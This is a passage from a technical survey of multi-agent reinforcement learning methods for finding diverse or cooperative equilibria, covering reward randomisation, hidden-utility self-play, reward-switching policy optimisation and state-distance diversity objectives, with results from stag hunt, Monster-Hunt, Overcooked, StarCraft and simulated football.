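| −20 | 0.955 | 9% | 0.4% |
| −50 | 0.981 | 4% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 0.990 | 2% | 0.02% |

Tang and colleagues also trained PPO agents at each of these four values, with ten seeds. The agents rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and did so less often as the loss grew. Neural networks may do even worse than the table suggests, because an untrained network usually gives its actions roughly equal probabilities. Most runs therefore probably start with a probability of hunting stag near 0.5, deep inside the hare basin, and changing the seed barely changes where they start.

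The size of a basin also depends on the training method. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, ran a stag hunt from every point of a 21-by-21 grid of starting policies. Ordinary policy gradient reached the cooperative equilibrium from 27.0 per cent of them. Their payoffs differed from those used above, so the match with the earlier bound is a coincidence. An update that accounts for how each agent's behaviour will change what the other learns next raised the figure to 42.6 per cent.

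### Shared rewards make this game easier

Tang and colleagues' hunters each maximise their own payoff. If they shared a reward, they would maximise the sum of their payoffs, which is 8 for two stags, 2 for two hares and $3+c$ for a mismatch. At $c=-5$, sharing the reward lowers the threshold from 6/7 to 2/7, and about 84 per cent of starting points lead to stag. The threshold stays just under one half even at $c=-100$. In a two-action matching game like this one, a shared reward always makes more starting points lead to the better solution than to the worse one.

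So the matrix game alone doesn't show that a fully cooperative team will get stuck on the worse solution. Longer games provide better evidence. In Monster-Hunt, two agents on a small grid earn 5 each for catching a monster together, lose 2 for meeting it alone and earn 2 for eating an apple. Ordinary policy gradient scored about 76 per episode. Sharing the reward raised this to 113, less than half of the 258 that Tang and colleagues reached by changing the reward in other ways.

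### Randomising the reward

Tang and colleagues' method, reward randomisation, relies on the fact that a solution with a tiny basin in one game may have a large basin in a similar game with different rewards. It requires a reward that is a weighted sum of features:

$$R_w(s,a^1,a^2)=\phi(s,a^1,a^2)^{\top}w$$

The vector $\phi$ records what happened, such as a joint catch or a lone meeting with the monster, and $w$ gives each event its value. The method then has four steps:

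1. Draw $N$ sets of weights at random, within a fixed range.
2. Train a separate pair of agents with ordinary policy gradient in each altered game.
3. Score every pair with the original reward and keep the best.
4. Train that pair further in the original game, since a solution to the altered game may not be an equilibrium there.

Before the last step, the critic trains alone for a while, because it has learned to predict the wrong reward.

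In a ten-round stag hunt with $c=-50$, agents trained the ordinary way hunted hare in every round, for a combined return of 20. Tang and colleagues also trained agents with $a$ set to 4 and the other three payoffs set to 0, so that hunting stag carried no risk. These agents learned to hunt stag and scored 74.8 in the original game, where the maximum is 80. Another altered game rewarded only mismatched choices, and the pair trained on it scored −470 under the original payoffs. Random rewards produce bad policies as well as good ones, so the scoring step is essential.

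For the one-round game, Tang and colleagues conclude in Theorem 2 that at least one of $N$ altered games yields the stag solution with probability at least $1-0.6^N$ if each game's four payoffs are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. This bound is 99.4 per cent for $N=10$. It does not depend on the original loss $c$, because the search never trains agents in the original game.

The 0.6 is slightly too low. In a quarter of the altered games, stag pays more whatever the partner does, and in another quarter hare does. In a third quarter it pays to match, and by symmetry half of those runs end with both hunters choosing stag. In the last quarter it pays to mismatch, so the hunters end up choosing different animals. Each game therefore has a 3/8 chance of success and a 0.625 chance of failure, which gives a 99.1 per cent chance of at least one success in ten games. The proof counts a mismatch game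 as a success if both hunters start by moving towards stag, although one of them later turns back. The success rate still doesn't depend on the original loss.

### Results in longer games

In Monster-Hunt, one of the useful altered rewards gave 5 points for a joint catch, 5 for meeting the monster alone and nothing for apples. The agents had no reason to avoid the monster, so they learned to cooperate, and their policies earned 218 under the original reward. Further training of the best pair raised the return to 258. Tang and colleagues compared the method with six alternatives, including a bonus for rarely seen situations and choosing the best of several ordinary runs, and all six ended with clearly lower returns. In Escalation, where agents earn points for moving together and the penalty for desertion grows with each shared step, removing the penalty was enough for the agents to find the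 best strategy.

The largest test used a simplified version of the online game Agar.io, in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two agents can surround prey more easily than one, but the larger agent can also eat its partner. An agent loses reward when it loses mass in the standard setting, but not in the aggressive setting. Tang and colleagues varied the bonus for eating the partner and how much the agents shared their rewards.

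| Training method | Standard return | Aggressive return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Best of several runs with different seeds | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Bonus for unfamiliar situations | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Best altered reward, before further training | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Best altered reward, after further training | 4.3 | 8.9 |

In the standard setting, ordinary repeated runs sometimes found cooperation, and randomising the reward added little. The aggressive setting shows across-run collapse more clearly. In the best ordinary runs, agents almost never hunted together, while agents trained with reward randomisation did so about twice per episode. These averages come from only three repetitions, but the gap is many times larger than the variation between them.

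The altered rewards also produced strategies the researchers had not planned. With a fully shared reward and the full bonus for eating a partner, the smaller agent waited in a corner for the larger one to eat it. With half the bonus, the agents sometimes took turns splitting themselves and feeding the pieces to each other.

Tang and colleagues found that they needed separate training runs. They tried to train a single policy to vary its behaviour with the weights, which it received as an input and which changed every episode. Training was unstable, and the policy showed within-run collapse, behaving almost identically whatever the weights were. They suspect that it learned mostly from the weights that made high rewards easy to get.

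### An agent that adapts to its opponent

The policies that lose in the scoring step can still serve as training partners. Tang and colleagues drew a random opponent from the set in each episode and trained a new agent against it. Only the critic received a label for the opponent, so the agent's policy had to use its memory to work out which opponent it was facing. It can't do this in a one-round game, where the agent must act before it has seen anything the opponent does.

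In Monster-Hunt, Tang and colleagues tested the agent with opponents it had not met in training. It made about 21 joint catches per episode with an opponent that tried to cooperate. With an opponent that only ate apples, it made fewer than 3 joint catches and ate about 14 apples itself. In Agar.io, they replaced a competitive opponent with a cooperative one halfway through the episode. The adaptive agent earned 2.5 in the second half, compared with 3.6 for a specialist in cooperation and 1.1 for a specialist in competition.

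The result in the ten-round stag hunt was less convincing. The agent hunted stag 9.3 times with a partner that always did so, but 3.6 times on average with a partner that always took the hare. At $c=-50$, it would lose about 180 points from those lone hunts.

An equilibrium with high returns can be risky to play with an unfamiliar partner. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) varied how strongly agents in a stag hunt avoided risk. Strongly risk-averse agents settled on hare, with team returns near 20, while less cautious agents hunted stag and reached about 60. But when the partner became erratic, the stag hunters lost a much larger share of their return. *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (2023) proposes the opposite adjustment, giving more weight to the best outcomes so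 that agents will accept the risk of hunting stag.

### What the designer has to know

Reward randomisation works only if someone can list the features that make up the reward. In the landmark task, a designer who treats the four landmarks as separate features can reward one team for going north and another for going south. This method would find all four solutions even if the northern landmark were closer and every ordinary run ended there. If the only feature is whether the agents met, changing its positive weight rescales the reward and leaves the preferred solution unchanged.

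Tang and colleagues argue that most games designed by people have a small set of suitable objects or events. They used only three features in Monster-Hunt and two in Escalation. In Agar.io, one of the two quantities they varied was the degree of sharing, which the original game doesn't reward. Choosing what to vary therefore requires some prior idea of which behaviours might be worth finding.

### Partners with hidden preferences

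People don't always play for the highest score, so a cooperator may need partners whose strategies the task reward would never produce. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) show this in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, using an Overcooked kitchen where the tomatoes are further away than the onions. They first built a partner population from self-play runs with different seeds. Every policy in it cooked only onion soup, and more seeds would probably have produced more policies that did the same. A cooperator trained with these policies ignored a person who was collecting tomatoes, and it ruined the soup by adding onions to the same pot.

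Their remedy, hidden-utility self-play, trains one agent to maximise the task reward and the other to maximise a hidden reward with random weights on events such as picking up an ingredient or delivering soup. The second agent then joins the partner population with its preference intact. Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing can arise from some hidden reward of this kind. The proof doesn't cover people who adapt to their partner, and in practice the search is limited to weighted sums of the events on the designer's list.

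Many different rewards lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers counted how often each event happened and kept the policies whose counts differed most. Removing this filter lowered performance in two of the three kitchens where they tested it, even though the population was larger. The final population had 36 policies, half with hidden preferences and half trained on the task reward with a diversity bonus. The cooperator then trained with all of them using MAPPO.

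The cooperator earned 277.9 with a scripted partner that kept putting tomatoes in the pot, while three cooperators whose training partners had all learned from the task reward earned between 15.6 and 23.3. The advantage was much smaller with models trained to imitate people, partly because those models reproduced only a narrow range of human play.

Yu and colleagues also recruited 60 volunteers, divided among five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and rated the agent from hidden-utility self-play as the most helpful. They then played for points, and all the agents did about equally well in the two simplest kitchens. In a kitchen with three pots, the hidden-utility agent earned 383 points with its human partners, while the others earned 317 to 324. It took 5.6 soups per game from the middle pot, and the others took at most 2.0. Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents had similarly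 neglected a pot.

A hidden reward can also conflict with the task. A partner that earns points for putting plates on the counter may never serve any soup. To prevent this, *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds the random event rewards to the task reward and limits their size and number. It uses the resulting policies as test partners for other methods. Quite different partners may have the same best response, so it selects a set of partners whose best responses differ.

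### Newer ways to vary the reward

Random event rewards have since become a common way to build partner populations. Ni and colleagues use them for both training and test partners in Overcooked. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, so they make the random reward for picking up a plate about three times as large as the one for placing an onion. Otherwise the more frequent event would dominate the total reward.

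Random weights can leave parts of the range empty while others get several similar draws. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, compared four ways to choose ten sets of weights for six features. One drew them at random. Another, the stratified grid, divided each weight's range into ten equal parts and used every part once. The other two used a small neural network or a language model to choose weights based on the results of 41 earlier sets. For each set, the researchers trained a population and a cooperator, and the ten cooperators then voted on every action. The table gives the task reward they earned with unfamiliar partners in three kitchens.

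| Agent | Random3 | Random0 Medium | Unident S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cooperators, stratified grid | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Ten cooperators, weights from small network | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Ten cooperators, weights from language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Ten cooperators, random weights | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ten cooperators, same weights | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| One cooperator, standard weights | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
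| Hidden-utility self-play | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.9 |

Varying the weights helped, and choosing them more carefully usually helped further. The small network's choices gave better results than random weights even though they covered only 63 per cent of the range, against 92 per cent for random weights, so a wide spread of rewards is evidently not the only thing that matters. Voting accounts for much of the gain over the single cooperator. Hidden-utility self-play did not use voting, so its low scores don't show that its partners were worse. The test partners had also trained with random weights on the task's features, which favours methods that prepare for this kind of variation.

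A method from 2026 needs no list of features. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, pick situations that came up during training and penalise partners for entering them:

$$\tilde R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})-\alpha\,\mathbb{1}[s_{t+1}\in\tilde S]$$

Here $\tilde S$ is the set of blocked states and $\alpha$ is the size of the penalty. In practice, the penalty grows as the partner gets closer to a blocked state. Blocking the usual route to a solution pushes the partner towards a different solution. Some states are essential, such as the one where an agent picks up an ingredient, so the method gradually unblocks states when blocking them causes a large drop in expected return. The cooperator trains on the original reward, half the time with these partners and half the time with copies of itself.

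Kang and colleagues tested the method on a task much like the four-player permutation game, in which four agents must reach four different goals on a grid. Their agents scored 957 in cross-play, while four earlier methods and plain self-play scored between 77 and 236. All of them scored above 940 in self-play. The researchers tuned their method separately for each environment. The high cross-play score could also mean that agents from separate runs had learned to favour the same assignment of goals.

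## Reward switching in Monster-Hunt: paying a new policy to differ from earlier ones

Reward randomisation can find new solutions only along features that a designer has listed. Another approach keeps the task's reward and trains policies one after another, giving each new policy an incentive to behave differently from the earlier ones. In the landmark task, if the first policy went north, the second would get no reward for going north and would have to find another landmark, and the third would have to avoid both. This targets across-run collapse, because the incentives change from one run to the next. It doesn't address within-run collapse, since each run still ends with one solution.

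*Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest early version of this idea. Its method, reward switching, gives a policy the task reward only when it behaves differently enough from every earlier policy. Otherwise, the training algorithm gives it an intrinsic reward for behaving differently.

### Earlier rewards for novelty

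The idea comes from evolutionary search. In novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley developed around 2011, a candidate solution scores well by being far from its nearest neighbours among the solutions found so far (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025, *Trajectory First*). MAP-Elites, introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015), also takes performance into account. The user picks a few features of behaviour and divides their range into cells, and the algorithm keeps the best solution found for each cell. This takes a very large number of trials (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018, *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*). Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018, *Diversity is All You Need*) dropped the task reward and trained simulated robots to develop skills that differed from each other, such as walking and jumping. Masood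 and Doshi-Velez (2019, *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*) trained policies in sequence and added a term to the objective for visiting different states from the earlier policies. Random network distillation (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*) instead gives an agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, without comparing it with other policies.

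### A minimum distance from every earlier policy

In round $k$, reward switching looks for the policy with the highest return that is at least a distance $\delta$ from all the policies found so far:

$$\theta_k=\arg\max_\theta J(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi_\theta,\pi_j)\ge\delta\ \text{ for all } j<k$$

The earlier policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_{k-1}$ are fixed and serve as the reference policies. Training 20 policies together would require a constraint for each of the 190 pairs, with all the policies changing at once. When the policies are trained one at a time, even the last round has only 19 constraints, and only one policy changes.

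The distance comes from the actions. Take a trajectory $\tau$, the record of one episode, and ask how likely the reference policy was to choose the same actions in the same situations. The negative log-likelihood is

$$\mathrm{NLL}(\tau;\pi_j)=-\sum_t\log\pi_j(a_t\mid s_t)$$

If the reference policy gives each action in a ten-step trajectory a probability of 0.9, the sum is about 1.05; if each probability is 0.2, the sum is about 16.1. The distance $D$ is the average of this sum over the new policy's trajectories.

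The KL divergence, a more common measure of the difference between policies, equals this average minus the new policy's entropy. Maximising it would therefore also push the new policy to become less random, which usually harms exploration, so Zhou and colleagues left the entropy term out.

The threshold has to suit the reference policy, because a policy that acts fairly randomly gives no action a very low probability. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculate the average negative log-likelihood of a completely random policy's trajectories under each reference policy and multiply it by a constant $\alpha$, which they set to 0.6 for Monster-Hunt. Suppose a reference policy gives its favourite of five actions a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.025. The average for random ten-step trajectories is then 29.7, so the threshold is 17.8. A ten-step trajectory needs at least five actions that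 the reference policy rarely takes to pass it.

With a low threshold, every trajectory may pass at the start, and the new policy can still end up like the old one. Raising the threshold too far makes training spend a long time on trajectories that fail. In tests with a simulated humanoid robot, $\alpha=0.5$ gave no more diversity than an ordinary restart, while $\alpha=2$ gave the most diverse pair of policies but slowed training. Zhou and colleagues suggest choosing a value at which the share of passing trajectories drops at first and then climbs quickly to 1.

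### Why not simply add a bonus?

A simpler method would add the distances to the return, each with its own weight:

$$J(\theta)+\sum_{j<k}\beta_j D(\pi_\theta,\pi_j)$$

Zhou and colleagues rejected this because the bonus arrives at every step and can change which behaviour is best. Over the 50 steps of a Monster-Hunt episode, a policy could collect about 184 points just by always choosing rare actions, given the reference policy from the example above and a weight of 1. That is about 3.7 points per step, while eating an apple earns only 2 under Tang and colleagues' rules.

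A small weight on the diversity bonus distorts the task less but weakens the incentive to differ from earlier policies. The weights usually have to shrink during training, which is hard to manage with many reference policies, and each additional distance makes the estimated objective noisier. When Zhou and colleagues trained a population with this kind of bonus, they tried seven weights between 0.001 and 1, and training converged only with the smallest. Later work has examined the choice between bonuses and constraints further.

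Reward switching avoids the trade-off by applying the threshold to each trajectory. Let $\kappa_j(\tau)$ be 1 if the trajectory is far enough from reference policy $j$ and 0 if it isn't, and let $\kappa(\tau)$ be 1 only if it is far enough from all of them. The reward at each step is then

$$\tilde r_t=\kappa(\tau)\,r_t+\lambda\sum_{j<k}\big(1-\kappa_j(\tau)\big)\,r^{\text{int}}(s_t,a_t;\pi_j)$$

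A trajectory that passes every threshold receives the ordinary task reward, with nothing extra for being even more unusual. A trajectory that fails any threshold receives only an intrinsic reward for moving away from the reference policies it resembles. Without this intrinsic reward, failed trajectories would receive no reward at all, and early in training they can make up most of a batch.

The weight $\lambda$ must not be too large, or a policy could do best by staying just below the threshold and collecting intrinsic reward. Zhou and colleagues prove that, if a task has $M$ sufficiently different policies that all achieve the highest possible return, $M$ rounds with a suitable $\lambda$ will find $M$ such policies. The proof assumes that every round finds a best policy, but in Monster-Hunt the first round ends in a poor equilibrium, so the evidence there is experimental.

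With ten or more rounds, the switch can make the intrinsic rewards fluctuate and destabilise training. Zhou and colleagues then smooth the switch by scaling the intrinsic reward for each reference policy by the average share of trajectories that are too close to that policy.

### Unlikely actions and surprising rewards

The method has two kinds of intrinsic reward:

$$r^{\text{int}}_{\text{B}}=-\log\pi_j(a_t\mid s_t),\qquad r^{\text{int}}_{\text{R}}=\big(f_j(s_t,a_t)-r_t\big)^2$$

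The likelihood-based reward, $r^{\text{int}}_{\text{B}}$, is higher for actions that the reference policy would rarely take. Its sum over a trajectory is the negative log-likelihood, so a policy that earns more of it gets closer to passing. But a policy can also earn it without changing its strategy. In StarCraft, a soldier who shoots then moves looks the same to a viewer as one who moves then shoots, although their action probabilities differ greatly at each step.

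The prediction-error reward, $r^{\text{int}}_{\text{R}}$, uses a network $f_j$ trained to predict the task reward from the reference policy's trajectories. Its predictions are accurate in states that policy often visited and poor elsewhere. Suppose the reference policy only ate apples, and the network predicts a reward of 0 when the agents reach the monster. If they catch it together, each gains 5 points, so the squared error is 25. An agent that meets it alone loses 2 points, so the squared error is 4.

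In a trajectory that hasn't passed the threshold, the 2-point penalty that makes hunting risky doesn't count, and even meeting the monster alone earns a positive reward. An agent can therefore practise approaching the monster before its partner has learned to join it.

Prediction error also gives the agent no credit for taking a new route if the route brings no reward and the network correctly predicts none. A policy that earns surprising rewards with familiar actions may still fail the threshold, which depends only on actions. Zhou and colleagues tested the likelihood-based reward alone, but not prediction error alone. They use the likelihood-based reward by default and add prediction error for harder tasks, including Monster-Hunt.

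### Four landmarks of different sizes

A simple single-agent test resembles the landmark task. In the hardest version, the four landmarks have random positions and rewards of 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The better landmarks are much smaller. The best is an eighth the size of the worst, so an exploring agent rarely touches it.

Reward switching found all four landmarks in four rounds, even with no intrinsic reward, and no other method in the main comparison learned to reach the smallest one. With a simple bonus in place of the switch, the method found at best the landmark worth 1.1. Diversity-inducing policy gradient usually found all four when their positions were fixed, but did no better than ordinary restarts when the positions varied. Withholding reward for old solutions was enough in this task because a new run could find the remaining landmarks by ordinary exploration.

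### Monster-Hunt

Cooperative solutions are harder to find in Monster-Hunt. The game takes place on a five-by-five grid with two agents, two apples and a monster that always moves towards the nearest agent. An apple reappears at a random place after an agent eats it, as does the monster after it meets an agent. Each agent earns its own reward, as in the stag hunt.

Zhou and colleagues sorted the equilibria into four types. In the first, which is the safe one, the agents eat apples separately. In the second and third, they wait together in a corner or at an edge until the monster comes to them. In the fourth, which is the best, they stay together and chase it. The table shows how many types each method found in 20 rounds.

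| Method | Types found, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Reward switching | 4 |
| Only the likelihood-based intrinsic reward | 3 |
| No intrinsic reward | 1 |
| Simple bonus instead of the switch | 2 |
| Reward randomisation | 3 |
| MAVEN, a multi-agent exploration method | 2 |
| Ordinary restarts | 1 |
| Diversity-inducing policy gradient | 1 |
| Random network distillation | 1 |

The last three methods found only apple-eating. Ordinary restarts are a clear example of across-run collapse, because new seeds led back to the same poor equilibrium. Reward randomisation found the chasing strategy but never waiting at an edge, even though it had a list of reward features and reward switching did not.

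When Zhou and colleagues removed the intrinsic reward, few trajectories passed the threshold at any point in training. The policy kept producing behaviour too close to apple-eating and had no signal to lead it elsewhere. With only the likelihood-based reward, it learned to cooperate but never to chase. Waiting in a different place requires different actions, and there are many places to wait, so a method that compares only actions can keep finding new versions of the same waiting strategy. The reward based on prediction error helped the search move beyond these versions.

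### Escalation

Escalation has a separate equilibrium for each possible length of cooperation. Two agents on the same kind of grid each earn 1 point when they step onto a lit square together, and the light then moves to a neighbouring square. If only one agent follows the light, it loses 0.9 times the number of steps they have cooperated so far, and the game ends. After ten joint steps, each agent has 10 points and would lose 9 by taking the next step alone, so an agent whose partner plans to stop there should stop too. The same reasoning applies after any number of steps, although both agents would earn most by never stopping.

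Ordinary restarts, diversity-inducing policy gradient and random network distillation found none of the cooperative equilibria. In its second round, reward switching learned the best one, in which the agents follow the light for the whole episode. Over ten rounds, the smoothed version found an average of 7.7 different equilibria. Without smoothing, it did about as well as reward randomisation.

In Escalation, a version of MAP-Elites that also uses policy gradients found ten strategies. Zhou and colleagues had given it ten cells based on the number of cooperative steps, which is what distinguishes the equilibria. In the hardest landmark test, the same algorithm found only 1.2 of the four landmarks on average, even with cells defined by the nearest landmark. It also stored many policies before they had finished learning, which raises the count without showing that each is a good solution. Still,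 the Escalation result suggests that a good description of the possible strategies can be more useful than a general measure of novelty.

### Why exploration bonuses don't solve this

Exploration bonuses also reward new behaviour, but they are meant to help one policy find the highest return. In random network distillation, one network has fixed random weights and another learns to copy its outputs in the situations the agent visits. The bonus is the copying error, which is large in unfamiliar situations. The bonus disappears as the second network learns, and *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as a serious drawback of the method.

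An exploration bonus fades, and even if it led one run to the chase, it would not push the next run toward a different strategy. A restarted run begins with fresh networks and no record of the strategy the last run found, so it faces the same incentives and is likely to find the same solution.

The bonus doesn't remove the risk of hunting either. The monster moves toward the agents on a grid of only 25 squares, so they soon become familiar with meeting it. After that, an agent still loses 2 points whenever it meets the monster without its partner.

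Reward switching can also help exploration, as it did in Escalation, but it keeps searching after finding the best solution. In some of Zhou and colleagues' tests, the first round, which is ordinary PPO, already had the highest return, so the later rounds were useful only for finding other ways to do the task.

A policy must still find an alternative strategy before any reward can reinforce it. Braun and colleagues report that diversity objectives often fail for this reason in robot tasks such as pushing a cube, where a different strategy may require a different sequence of contacts. The policies can then collapse to a single strategy. To prevent this, they first search over whole movements, then use the varied movements that work to train the policies.

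When exploration is easier, withholding the reward for repeated strategies may be enough. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, trained agents to find weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalkeeper of an ice hockey video game. A new agent earned nothing for a goal if an earlier agent had scored with the same type of shot from within two metres of the same spot. Twenty ordinary restarts found two ways to score, while ten rounds of this method found those two and eight more. The agents received no bonus for being different, but Fuchs and colleagues chose a training algorithm with strong exploration and asked the game's developers what should count as a different shot.

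### StarCraft, and the cost in return

Zhou and colleagues also tried two small StarCraft battles in which the agents share a reward. In the easier one, two marines fight one enemy that can attack only at close range. In the harder one, two large walking machines called colossi fight 64 small, fast enemies. Each method trained four policies, and the researchers counted the distinct strategies by watching the games.

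| Method | Colossi | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Reward switching | 4 | 4 |
| Ordinary restarts | 2 | 2 |
| Diversity-inducing policy gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Population with a distance bonus | 2 | 3 |
| Population with a trajectory-diversity bonus | 3 | 1 |

In the harder battle, six rounds produced six different strategies. In one, the colossi stood on a cliff and shot at distant enemies, who wandered around below. In another, one colossus blocked a mountain pass and drew the enemies' attacks while its partner fired from behind.

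These counts are small and depend on what a viewer considers different. In a separate check of the harder battle, ordinary restarts found one strategy, not two. But an automatic score would have been more misleading. When Zhou and colleagues applied a common diversity measure, based on action probabilities, to identical-looking policies from ordinary restarts, the policies scored 0.981 out of a maximum of 1.

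The loss in return varied by task. The policies for the harder StarCraft battle had a median win rate of 98.4 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the best method at the time. Later rounds often did worse with simulated robots. The average return of a one-legged hopping robot fell from 1,741 in the first round to 841 in the fifth, while that of the humanoid robot fell only from 3,146 to 2,707. The method sets no minimum return, so once it has found the good solutions it can go on to worse ones. Some rounds also fail and repeat an earlier strategy.

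Zhou and colleagues did not test whether their policies cooperate with unfamiliar partners or help train an agent that does. In *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, Fu, Du and colleagues (2023) found that reward switching produced fewer strategies than ordinary restarts in two of three simulated football scenarios.

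## Simulated football: measuring difference by the states reached

Reward switching measures the difference between policies by their actions, but many actions in football change nothing. In their 2023 paper on state distances, Fu and colleagues argue that a diversity objective works only as well as its measure of difference. Like reward switching, their method trains policies one after another, but it compares them by the positions that the players and the ball reach.

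### Three routes across a grid

The paper's simplest example is a five-by-five grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the bottom right, moving only right or down, so every route takes eight moves. Two routes alternate between the two moves, one starting with down and the other with right, so both follow the diagonal like staircases. A third runs along the edge of the grid. Most people would call the two staircases similar and the edge route different.

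| Measure | Two staircases | Staircase and edge route |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between actions | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence between trajectories | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Share of steps with different actions | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Distance between positions, step by step | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Earth mover's distance between positions | 5.7 | 11.3 |

The first two measures have the same value for each of the pairs. In each pair, one policy always goes down from the starting square and the other always goes right. Each gives the other's action a probability of 0, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence reaches its maximum, $\log 2$ or about 0.69, whenever two deterministic policies take different routes, however close the routes are.

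The third measure ranks the pairs the wrong way round. The two staircases share four diagonal squares, counting the start, and leave each one in different directions. The agent acts on eight squares per route, and a shared square counts once for each route, so the policies disagree on 8 of 16. The edge route and the staircase that starts the other way share only the start before they reach the goal, so they disagree on 2 of 16.

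The last two measures use positions. The two staircases are on diagonally adjacent squares, $\sqrt2$ apart, after every odd move, and on the same square after every even move. The step-by-step distance is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, $\sqrt{4\times 2}\approx 2.8$. The earth mover's distance is the least total distance needed to move one route's squares onto the other's, which is $4\sqrt2\approx 5.7$. The published figures for the edge route look slightly low, since a route that follows the top and right edges all the way gives a step-by-step distance of 5.7 and an earth mover's distance of 14.1, but the ranking is the same.

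Checking whether two policies visit the same states is not enough either, because it doesn't measure how far apart those states are. A route along the top edge may share no squares with the route just below it or with one along the bottom edge. By overlap alone, both are completely different from the top route, even though one is right next to it.

### The idle footballer

The same problem affects whole teams in Google Research Football, a simulated football game. Fu and colleagues describe a player who stands far behind the attack and takes no part in it. If this player moves at random, an action-based measure shows a large difference from earlier policies, even though the attack is the same.

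With the reference policy from the earlier reward-switching example, an idle player who takes a rare action adds 3.7 to the distance at that step, compared with 0.1 for the favourite action. Taking rare actions while idle is easier to learn than a new attack and does not worsen the score. The game also has duplicate actions, which differ in name but not in effect. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly notes that increasing entropy adds randomness but does not guarantee meaningful diversity.

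Action-based measures do better when every action matters. In the StarCraft battles both soldiers have to fight, and in the humanoid task the actions directly change how the robot moves. Reward switching matched one of the two new methods on the humanoid, scoring 0.53 for the average difference in joint forces. The other new method scored 0.71.

### Distance between states

Fu and colleagues define the difference between two policies as

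$$D(\pi_i,\pi_j)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim\gamma}\big[g(d(s,s'))\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is a way of pairing states visited by one policy with states visited by the other, $d$ is the distance between the two states in a pair, and $g$ rescales that distance. The formula compares individual states and then averages the results. Averaging the states first can hide a difference. For example, a team that attacks down the left wing in half its games and the right wing in the other half has the same average position as a team that always attacks through the middle.

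Fuchs and colleagues had this problem in ice hockey because they described each earlier agent's strategy by its average shot position. One agent shot from two places, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots were more than two metres from the average, so later agents could still earn reward for copying those shots.

To train a policy with the state distance, Fu and colleagues turn it into an intrinsic reward at each step. One version uses a radial basis function, or RBF, kernel, which measures how close two states are on a scale from 0 to 1:

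$$r^{\text{RBF}}(s_h)=\frac1H\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\pi_j}\Big[-\exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert s_h-s'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\Big]$$

$H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $s'$ is a state from the stored games of the earlier policy $\pi_j$. The reward penalises being near these old states, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the penalty fades with distance. With $\sigma^2=0.02$, the value used in the paper, an old state at distance 0.1 counts for 0.78 of the full penalty, and one at distance 0.4 for only 0.02. Moving further away than that barely increases the reward.

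The other version trains a network $f_j$ to score states:

$$r^{\text{WD}}(s_h)=\frac1H\Big(f_j(s_h)-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\pi_j}\big[f_j(s')\big]\Big)$$

The network learns to give high scores to states the new policy visits and low scores to states the old one visited. The scores of two states cannot differ by more than the distance between them, so a policy earns a large reward only in states far from the old ones. With the best possible scores, the rewards for an episode add up on average to the Wasserstein distance, the earth mover's distance applied to probabilities.

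Unlike the RBF penalty, this reward doesn't fade with distance. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that use such distances, confirms that the learned score stays informative when two sets of states barely overlap. It also warns that the limit on the scores is delicate to enforce and that the network can overfit small batches. Fu and colleagues enforce the limit only roughly, by keeping every network weight between −0.01 and 0.01.

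### Weights that adjust themselves

The full method is state-based intrinsic-reward policy optimisation, or SIPO. Like reward switching, it requires each new policy to lie at least $\delta$ from every earlier one. It handles this constraint with Lagrange multipliers, which are adjustable weights $\lambda_j$, one for each earlier policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda_j\ge 0}\ J(\pi)+\sum_{j<i}\lambda_j\big(D(\pi,\pi_j)-\delta\big)$$

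A round has five steps:

1. Start a new policy with every weight at 0.
2. Play a batch of games and compute the intrinsic reward against the stored games of each earlier policy.
3. Add the intrinsic rewards, multiplied by their weights, to the task reward, and update the policy with PPO.
4. Raise the weight for any earlier policy that is still closer than $\delta$, and lower the others. Then return to step 2.
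5. When training ends, store games played by the finished policy for later rounds.

The update in step 4 is

$$\lambda_j\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(\lambda_j+\eta\,(\delta-D(\pi,\pi_j)),\ 0,\ \lambda_{\max}\big)$$

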